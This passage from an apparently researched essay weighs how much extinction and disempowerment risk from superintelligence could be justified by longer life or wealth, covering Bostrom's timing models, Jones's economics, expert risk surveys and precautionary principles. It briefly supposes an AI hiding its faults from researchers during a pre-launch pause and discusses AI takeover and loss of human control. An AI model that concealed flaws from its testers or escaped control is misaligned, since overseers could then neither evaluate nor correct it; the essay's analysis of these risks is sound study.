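| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Added years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

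The best waiting time is fairly stable in the middle column but ranges from no wait to 29 years in the last. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. Even a launch on the best date would be dangerous. In the bottom row of the middle column, people wait more than eight years and then launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

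### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the time before launch into phase 1, which lasts until artificial general intelligence exists, and phase 2, a deliberate pause before developers deploy it widely. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

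If such a system exists today and the risk of catastrophe is 50%, a pause lowers the risk to about 35% in the first 0.3 years and to 26% after another year. Progress then slows to 5% a year, and launching becomes the best choice in the model. The best pause is less than four months if the risk starts at 5%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80% or more.

Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If people could build it immediately, they would do better in the model to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launch than to let the five years pass first. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but fewer people die waiting.

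The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has observed. An AI that could hide its faults from researchers would make the burst much smaller. The advice also depends on people being able to stop once they have the system, after years of going as fast as they could.

In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore has an 80% chance of passing. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

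If the system exists today and later progress is 5% a year, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at a slightly higher risk. Testing leaves people better off in both cases, but the improvement is less than 4% with tests this weak.

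### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date depends on the person. By the stopping rule, an 80-year-old should accept an AI risk of about 33%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying this year and should wait for a risk below 1%, at least until they are older. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should want an earlier launch.

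Bostrom then considers a prioritarian view, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He concludes that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier date than averaging everyone's interests.

Whether the old count as badly off is harder to decide, because they have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because they have lived less so far, so Bostrom gives the young no extra weight on that ground.

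Bostrom also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about seventy. That idea would make the best launch date much later, because the young would risk losing most of a complete life while the old had little left to gain. He suspects that people who find it attractive are thinking of the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

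The argument from poverty assumes that poor people would receive the treatments. Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader worried that only billionaires would get them. If 3,000 billionaires each gained 1,360 years and nobody else gained any, the average life would lengthen by about four hours. Unless somebody guarantees poor people access, their poverty is a weak reason to hurry, because a successful launch might do little for them and a failed one would kill them along with everyone else.

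Bostrom also worries that the decision-makers might always be healthy and middle-aged. They would have reason to wait longer than the old and sick would like, and when the chosen date arrived, a new group of healthy people might put it off again. In the simple model, the delays would eventually end once the risk fell low enough even for them, but that could take a long time if safety research were slow.

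### One patient or eight billion

Unlike surgery on a patient who has agreed to it, launching a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including those who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he does not demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban.

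Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever ought to decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation but a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery, because even a majority vote would impose the risks of superintelligence on an unwilling minority.

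Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. If so, the 97% limit applies equally to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, but by most people's standards a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because the survivors of the first plan could have children and rebuild. The same comparison applies to a 20% risk, where the equivalent plan kills one person in five.

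Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only that taking a 97% risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally bad. His first point is correct. The second would be more convincing if the danger came from technology in general, but developers who launched a system that they gave a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing progress.

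Häggström is also appalled that Bostrom's tables include a case in which people should launch immediately at a 95% risk. That entry assumes that safety research makes no progress and that people do not discount the future. With a 3% discount rate, the same entry is "never".

### Children, continuity and the end of the world

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a broader objection in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that a calculation of healthy years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end, as well as some people's wish to live in a world they understand. Häggström likewise expects that an average person, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 20%, or even 1%.

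Bostrom discusses love for other people. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. On the desire to understand the world, he points out that most people already live among devices they cannot explain, and that AI could teach them. He leaves the wish that the world not end to a separate analysis, which he says he may never write.

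That omission matters more than the others because hardly anyone has an opposite wish that would offset concern for future generations. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much difference this concern could make. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's first timing model is eight months away, and people can then expect to live another 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of this for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,000 years, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In Bostrom's own terms, a much longer wait can require only a small sacrifice, so even a modest concern for future generations changes the best launch date a great deal.

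Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and questioned the whole approach. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories have votes, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

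Both can be right about governments. States spend far more on pensions than on the distant future, but they also plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries, and few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile. The survey evidence is mixed too. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that people who were simply asked about human extinction did not judge it uniquely bad, but many more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

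Bostrom writes that the paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this disclaimer as a way of avoiding responsibility, since Bostrom can always say that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan without the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. That possibility is a reason to quote him carefully, but it does not make his calculation wrong.

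### Survival without control

In Bostrom's models, launching superintelligence either gives people long, healthy lives or kills them. The models leave out disempowerment, so in effect they count an outcome as a success if people lose control but live long and well. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that the tolerable chance of building one could therefore be "plausibly as high as 100%". Altman and Brockman, who rank human control above superintelligence, would have to reject that conclusion.

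How long to delay a launch depends on the value of self-government as well as on the number of deaths. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a further 30% chance of leaving people comfortable but powerless. If only deaths matter, the risk is 20% and under the stopping rule it is time to launch. Someone who thinks powerlessness is as bad as death would put the risk at 50% and wait another nine years. Someone who thinks it is half as bad would put the risk at 35% and wait between five and six years.

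Some outcomes could be worse than death. One LessWrong reader feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better, but this does not rule out cruelty. If failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk under the stopping rule would fall from 20% to 10%, and the wait when starting from a 50% risk would grow from nine years to 16.

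### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, or even confidence that one was coming, could considerably delay the best date to launch superintelligence. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive then.

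If the system exists today and the risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If death rates had already fallen as low as superintelligence could make them, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom adds that the best pause would be shorter if weaker AI instead made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons.

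One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough against ageing is. His main tables therefore assume that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Others asked why he had ignored cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He said medicine against ageing would be more popular but has advanced slowly.

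Medicine could make a difference without defeating ageing. Anything that halved Bostrom's hazard rate of 2.5% would lower the acceptable AI risk from 20% to 11% and lengthen the wait from nine years to 15. Preserving everyone who died would have the same effect if half of them could later be revived. Existing AI might help with either without becoming more intelligent, and Bostrom takes this as another reason for any pause to come late, when AI can do more for medicine. It is also a reason to use more of today's AI for medicine, with or without a pause.

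### The case for the living

Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* were glad that it counted the deaths during a delay. One argued that the billions of people a delay would harm are not an abstraction, since they include the readers' own parents. This reader also objected to the impersonal view because, if more than 10²³ future people might exist, their interests will always outweigh those of everyone alive today, which become negligible. The reader thought that a moral theory with that result does not deserve to be taken seriously.

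An opponent replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, and that the disease does the harm, not the regulator. The supporter compared a government that forces AI companies to stop to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. The supporter is right that people who die because of a law lose just as much whether we call their loss a harm or a forgone benefit. But the comparison again assumes that the surgeon endangers only one patient. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping it is not a crime against the patient, even though the patient may die.

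The supporter admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Suppose the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year. The stopping rule is then to launch at once if we use either Bostrom's hazard rate or the world's actual death rate. If we use the assumed extinction hazard of 0.1%, the rule is to wait 16 years, during which about a billion people would die.

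## How much risk greater wealth can justify

Abundance includes wealth as well as longer life, and superintelligence might make people many times richer. But extra money matters less to people the more they have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Another $10,000 a year could move a poor family out of a damp flat, while a millionaire would hardly notice it. Becoming a hundred times richer would make someone far less than a hundred times better off, whereas they would lose everything if they died. Even an enormous gain in wealth may therefore justify only a small risk of death.

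### Working out the limit

How much risk greater wealth can justify depends on how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. This is relative risk aversion, or curvature for short. With a curvature of 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. With a curvature of 2, doubling their income divides it by four, and with a curvature of 3, by eight.

The calculation also depends on the value placed on life itself. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones started from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers assign to the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 for each remaining year, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

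So call today's consumption 1, the value of a year of life today 6, and the value of being dead 0. With curvature 2, a year with consumption *c* is worth

7 − 1/*c*

The 7 is there because the formula has to give 6 when *c* is 1. As *c* grows without limit, 1/*c* shrinks to nothing and a year of life is worth 7. If *p* is the chance of death, unlimited wealth is worth the gamble when

(1 − *p*) × 7 > 6

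which means when *p* is below 1/7, or 14%. With curvature 3, the formula is 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²). The most a year can be worth is then 6.5, and the limit is 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%.

With a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, 6 + ln *c*, and has no ceiling. A tenfold rise in income adds 2.3, which raises the value of a year from 6 to 8.3, so the largest risk that rise can justify is 2.3/8.3, or 28%.

| Income rises | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
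|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Without limit | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 7.7% |

With curvature 2 or 3, the first doubling of income justifies more than half of the risk that unlimited wealth would. Jones finds the bottom entry under curvature 1 "unappealing", and says that much of economics assumes a higher curvature for this kind of reason. The maximum risk that unlimited wealth justifies is still sensitive to the inputs. It equals 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*v*), where γ is the curvature and *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A simulation in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a curvature of 1.5 and a *v* of 4, which would put the maximum at 33%.

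Longer life raises the justifiable risk far more than greater wealth does. If life also doubles in length, unlimited wealth with curvature 2 is worth 2 × 7 = 14 instead of 7. The gamble is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 14 > 6, which means up to a 57% risk. Doubling the length of life with no extra wealth would already justify a 50% risk, because in this calculation extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. If added years are worth less and less, as Bostrom assumes, a doubled life is worth about 1.7 times as much, and the 57% falls to about 50%.

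### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year it runs, it makes them 10% richer but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. They should keep running it as long as the growth is worth more than the risk. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

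With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With curvature 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start under either curvature, because 2% × 6 is already more than the 10% growth rate. Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says that the two risk figures are "completely made up". Even so, the conclusion can depend heavily on whether the annual risk is 1% or 2%, a difference nobody knows how to measure.

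His second model calculates what one-off, rather than annual, risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The alternative is a world that never uses the AI and grows at 2% a year.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
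| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At curvature 2, unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk here, half the 14% above, because people who decline the gamble get richer too. Jones in effect discounts future years at 2% a year, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying. Ordinary growth then raises the value of the average discounted year from 6 to 6.5, compared with 7 under unlimited wealth, so the justified risk is (7 − 6.5)/7, or 7.1%. If existing AI raised ordinary growth to 4%, the justified risk would fall to 4.8%, because people would have less to gain from superintelligence.

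Discounting also explains why the figures for longer life are lower than 57%. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but most of the added years are far in the future, so the discounted total of all years lived rises by only a third.

When Jones puts more weight on the future, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth but rises if it also cuts the death rate. At curvature 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer as well. The 91% figure depends on the alternative being never to have the AI or its medicine. If people could get the same death rate 20 years later at a much lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones says that it may be best to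 delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner found the same dividing line. If curvature is above 1, people should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If it is 1 or below, they should tolerate much more, especially if growth is faster. Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that accumulates as AI produces more. Faster growth then shortens humanity's expected survival after an AI takeover, and in their formula, quadrupling the growth rate halves it.

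### What to spend on reducing the risk

Even if advanced AI is worth its risks, reducing those risks can still be worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He compares the problem with Covid-19. In 2020, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back their own activity, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it threatened. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

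How much to spend on safety depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of that avoidable part. Counting only people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

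Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. In the other third it was usually zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money hardly reduced it. In the main case, optimal spending would fall to zero if spending were only a third as effective. Nobody has measured how effective it is, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But even 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, is far more than the $100 million that Toby Ord estimated the world spent in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is far too low, since it leaves out regulation and work done for other reasons.

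In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar view of catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on prevention. They also argue that a democratic government could not adopt a policy based on the vast number of future people, because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

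### When faster growth makes people safer

Wealth may lower the risk as well as compensate for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technological development in general often reduces the total chance of a catastrophe, even if it raises the danger for a while.

Their argument is simplest when the danger comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose society must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. If that takes a century, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance is 22%. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would remain constant and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Going back to the technology of 1924, when the hazard rate may have been lower, wouldn't help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

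All this assumes that later stages are safer, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend that assumption by appealing to diminishing marginal utility. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for example by banning a risky production process or funding pandemic detection. While people are poor, extra consumption matters so much to them that the planner gives up none of it, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow rich, extra consumption matters less, so the planner gives up more of it for safety and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have described pollution in the same way.

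Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if curvature is above 1. At 1 or below, the planner always values extra consumption too highly to cut the hazard fast enough. So the same curvature that makes rich people reluctant to gamble also makes them willing to give up consumption for safety.

The benefit is modest, however. In one simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap to the technology and wealth of ten years from now raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If the leap required building superintelligence, and building it carried a one-off extinction risk above about 1.1%, the leap would lower the chance of survival. Even a leap past every remaining danger would justify a one-off risk of at most 35%.

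That one-off risk is what most people fear from superintelligence, and it comes from developing the technology, not from living with it. The effect of speed on this risk is unclear. If developers work twice as fast, the danger lasts half as long. The total risk then stays the same if the yearly danger doubles, but it doubles if the yearly danger quadruples, perhaps because several hurried projects make one another more dangerous. Never developing the technology would avoid this risk completely.

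Good policy can shift the argument back in favour of moving faster, provided that a single safety measure covers all the activity under way at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works this way however many biology experiments are running, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

The result also assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which riskier technology arrives sooner but safety improves no faster, and humanity's chance of survival drops from positive to zero. This seems a fair worry about AI if capabilities can improve in months while laws and safety research take years.

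Finally, the planner in the model always chooses the best policy. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, commenters on an early draft by Aschenbrenner objected that fear of conquest by rivals can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also deny that their argument is a reason to leave risky technologies unregulated.

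A version from December 2025 says that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), an essay on that version in the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that people should express caution by steering, not braking. This goes too far, because the safest growth rate could be positive and still be lower than the one AI companies are aiming for. The essay itself quotes a passage that allows for this, since faster growth adds to the danger when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

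### Who takes the risk and who gets the wealth

In the calculations so far, everyone faces the same risk and receives the same reward. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With curvature 2, unlimited wealth justifies a 29% risk of death for someone who consumes half the American average, but only 7% for someone who consumes twice the average. An average limit would be too low for the poorer person and too high for the richer one.

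The formula fails for the very poor. It gives a year of life a value of zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and their lives are plainly worth living, so the formula is no reason to think they should accept any risk, however large, to become rich.

Ordinary households might not become rich in any case. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, leaving them 25% poorer. With curvature 2, the value of a year of life to them falls from 6 to about 5.7, so they should refuse the advance even if it carried no risk of death. In Chen's model, which was written largely by AI, households cannot protect themselves by buying shares in privately held AI companies. They may therefore want to block AI that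 would be good for society as a whole, though Chen notes that this result holds only when extinction is left out. The proposed remedy is redistribution, which would work even if governments wasted much of the money, because there would be so much of it. Governments would still have to choose to redistribute, and people who had lost their economic and political influence could not force them to.

Sharing the wealth widely would also do more to justify the risk than creating more of it. At curvature 2, doubling everyone's income justifies a 7.7% risk for everyone, while making a few people a hundred times richer justifies a 14% risk for them and none for anyone else.

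The people who decide may bear only a small part of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers, either of whom can ruin both. Suppose development costs 1, each developer would lose 10 if ruined, and the chance of success is 80%. A developer that counts only its own loss goes ahead if success is worth more than 3.75. If it counts both losses, it should go ahead only if success is worth more than 6.25. The gap is much wider when the other party is the rest of humanity. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms in a large enough market will race to build AGI even when they should expect to lose by achieving it.

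### Adding a value for self-government

Like Bostrom's models, the 14% limit counts comfortable disempowerment as a success. To correct this, suppose that a year of life is worth 6 today and that self-government accounts for *s* of that value. If superintelligence stays under human control, people keep *s* and the limit is still 14%. If people lose control but gain unlimited wealth, a year is worth 7 − *s*.

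Let *p* be the chance that everyone dies and *q* the chance of comfortable disempowerment. With curvature 2, the gamble is worth

(1 − *p* − *q*) × 7 + *q* × (7 − *s*) = 7 − 7*p* − *sq*

This is more than 6 when

7*p* + *sq* < 1

If life also doubles in length, the 1 on the right becomes a 4. The table shows how much risk of death people should then accept if there is also a 30% chance of comfortable disempowerment.

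| Value of self-government (*s*) | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and life twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 57% |
| 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% |
| 3 | 1% | 44% |
| 4 | Refuse at any risk | 40% |

The share of income someone would give up to keep self-government indicates the size of *s*. With curvature 2, halving someone's income lowers the value of a year from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the whole gain from unlimited wealth. Anyone who would give up more than half their income to keep self-government should therefore turn down any amount of money in exchange for it, even with no risk of death. With curvature 3, a willingness to give up about 30% is enough. Logarithmic utility again gives a different answer, because enough extra income can make up for any loss. Someone with an *s* of 1 would give up self-government for an income 2.7 times as high.

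Longer life is much harder to refuse than greater wealth. Someone offered unlimited wealth and a doubled lifespan, with no risk of death, should turn the offer down for the sake of self-government only if *s* is above 4, which is two-thirds of everything that makes life worth living today. Medicine is therefore the strongest temptation to give up control, and greater wealth adds little to it once people are reasonably well off.

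Some people will object to weighing self-government against wealth at all. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes minimum levels for things such as rights and agency, below which institutions may not simply offset losses with gains elsewhere. It also recommends reporting expected benefits and possible losses side by side. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does this for an irreversible loss of human control. In its main scenario, one way of pacing AI development lowers the chance of losing control from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years. Almost everyone would find that choice easy. But if a slower plan lowered the risk from 8% to 4% and postponed a cure for cancer, people would have to decide how much control is worth, even if they never put a number on it.

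## Caution when the probabilities are unknown

Limits such as 7.7%, 14% or 20% are useful only to people who know roughly how large the risk from superintelligence is. Informed people's estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are this uncertain. Most favour caution, but it is often unclear which choice is the cautious one.

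### How far apart the estimates are

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Individual experts are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

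*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several high estimates of the chance of extinction from people who have worked at the leading labs. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Klainerman, a mathematician, considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated.

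These people are estimating the chances of different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe in their survey could be a financial loss of $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive, so these figures are not necessarily more alarming than the 3% chance of extinction this century that they cite from an earlier forecasting tournament.

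### Why an average is a weak guide

Averaging the estimates does not settle whether to go ahead, because the answer depends on the kind of average. Suppose that disempowerment is as bad as death, and that greater wealth can justify at most a 14% risk of death. The researchers' median of 5% then favors going ahead, but their mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers, favors stopping. The mean would be the right figure to use if every researcher were equally likely to be right, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

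Listening only to people who have studied the danger creates a different problem, because worried people are more likely to study it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how the audience at an event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, and the paper attributes part of the gap between their answers and the researchers' to the kind of people who chose to come.

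Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question was about automating all labour instead of matching people in most professions. Their answers about extinction varied less. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions gave medians of 5%, except for one that gave 10%.

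Estimates can also agree because they were copied. Kauk gave 241 language models the question the researchers had been asked, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is much narrower than the researchers', but the models were probably repeating what people had written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters. Human experts also read one another, and estimates that rest on the same few arguments are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

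The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom", much as Amodei objects to talk of cosmic dice. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he complains that people at AI companies talk about the probability as if their own choices could not change it. He also thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is so hard. Some estimates are explicitly conditional on a choice. For example, *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

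An average of experts' estimates doesn't show how much people could learn from more research. If half the experts put the chance of losing control at 1% and half put it at 29%, the average is 15%, the same as if they all said 15%. But when the experts disagree, research that showed which half was right could change the decision, so there is more reason to wait for it.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

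Ordinary decision theory works well when people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes. Maximin needs no probabilities. People who follow it compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose the option *a* with the largest min *u*(*a*, *s*)

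where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* if the world turns out to be in state *s*, and "min" picks the state in which that value is lowest.

If superintelligence might kill everyone and a world without it were safe, maximin would rule out building it, however small the chance of extinction. Maximin is hard to accept as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way there. Even without superintelligence, an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, so the worst outcome of each option is extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

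In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner kept maximin but limited it to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum they can be sure of.
3. The options they would reject could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

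Gardiner also counted only realistic outcomes, and Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate change, says everyone working on the subject seems to agree. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but whether it is realistic is disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that the survey of researchers took existential risk for granted. Still, a possibility that the median researcher puts at 5% is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. The wide range of estimates also comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities.

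Bostrom's comparison with surgery conflicts with the condition that people care little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of. Without new medicine, everyone now alive will die, so that minimum is about 40 more years at best, and people care a great deal about living longer than that. The condition fits wealth much better, because extra money means less to people who already have plenty.

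Gardiner's principle supports a delay better than a ban for most people, because waiting ten years means giving up far less than never building superintelligence. It supports neither for people too old or ill to survive the wait. The principle also applies only if waiting guarantees the minimum, which it won't if somebody else builds a dangerous superintelligence in the meantime.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that a handful of practices in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that no single principle could capture them all. If so, caution about superintelligence could still be reasonable where Gardiner's conditions aren't met, but its supporters would need another way to say how much caution is enough.

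### Precaution against acting and against waiting

A stronger precautionary principle requires serious measures to prevent any serious harm that people cannot rule out, whatever the possible gains. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Building superintelligence might end humanity, but not building it might leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic that superintelligence could have stopped. The precautions could also be dangerous. Nielsen thinks making every superintelligence safe would seem to require surveillance of everybody, which a future tyrant would find very useful.

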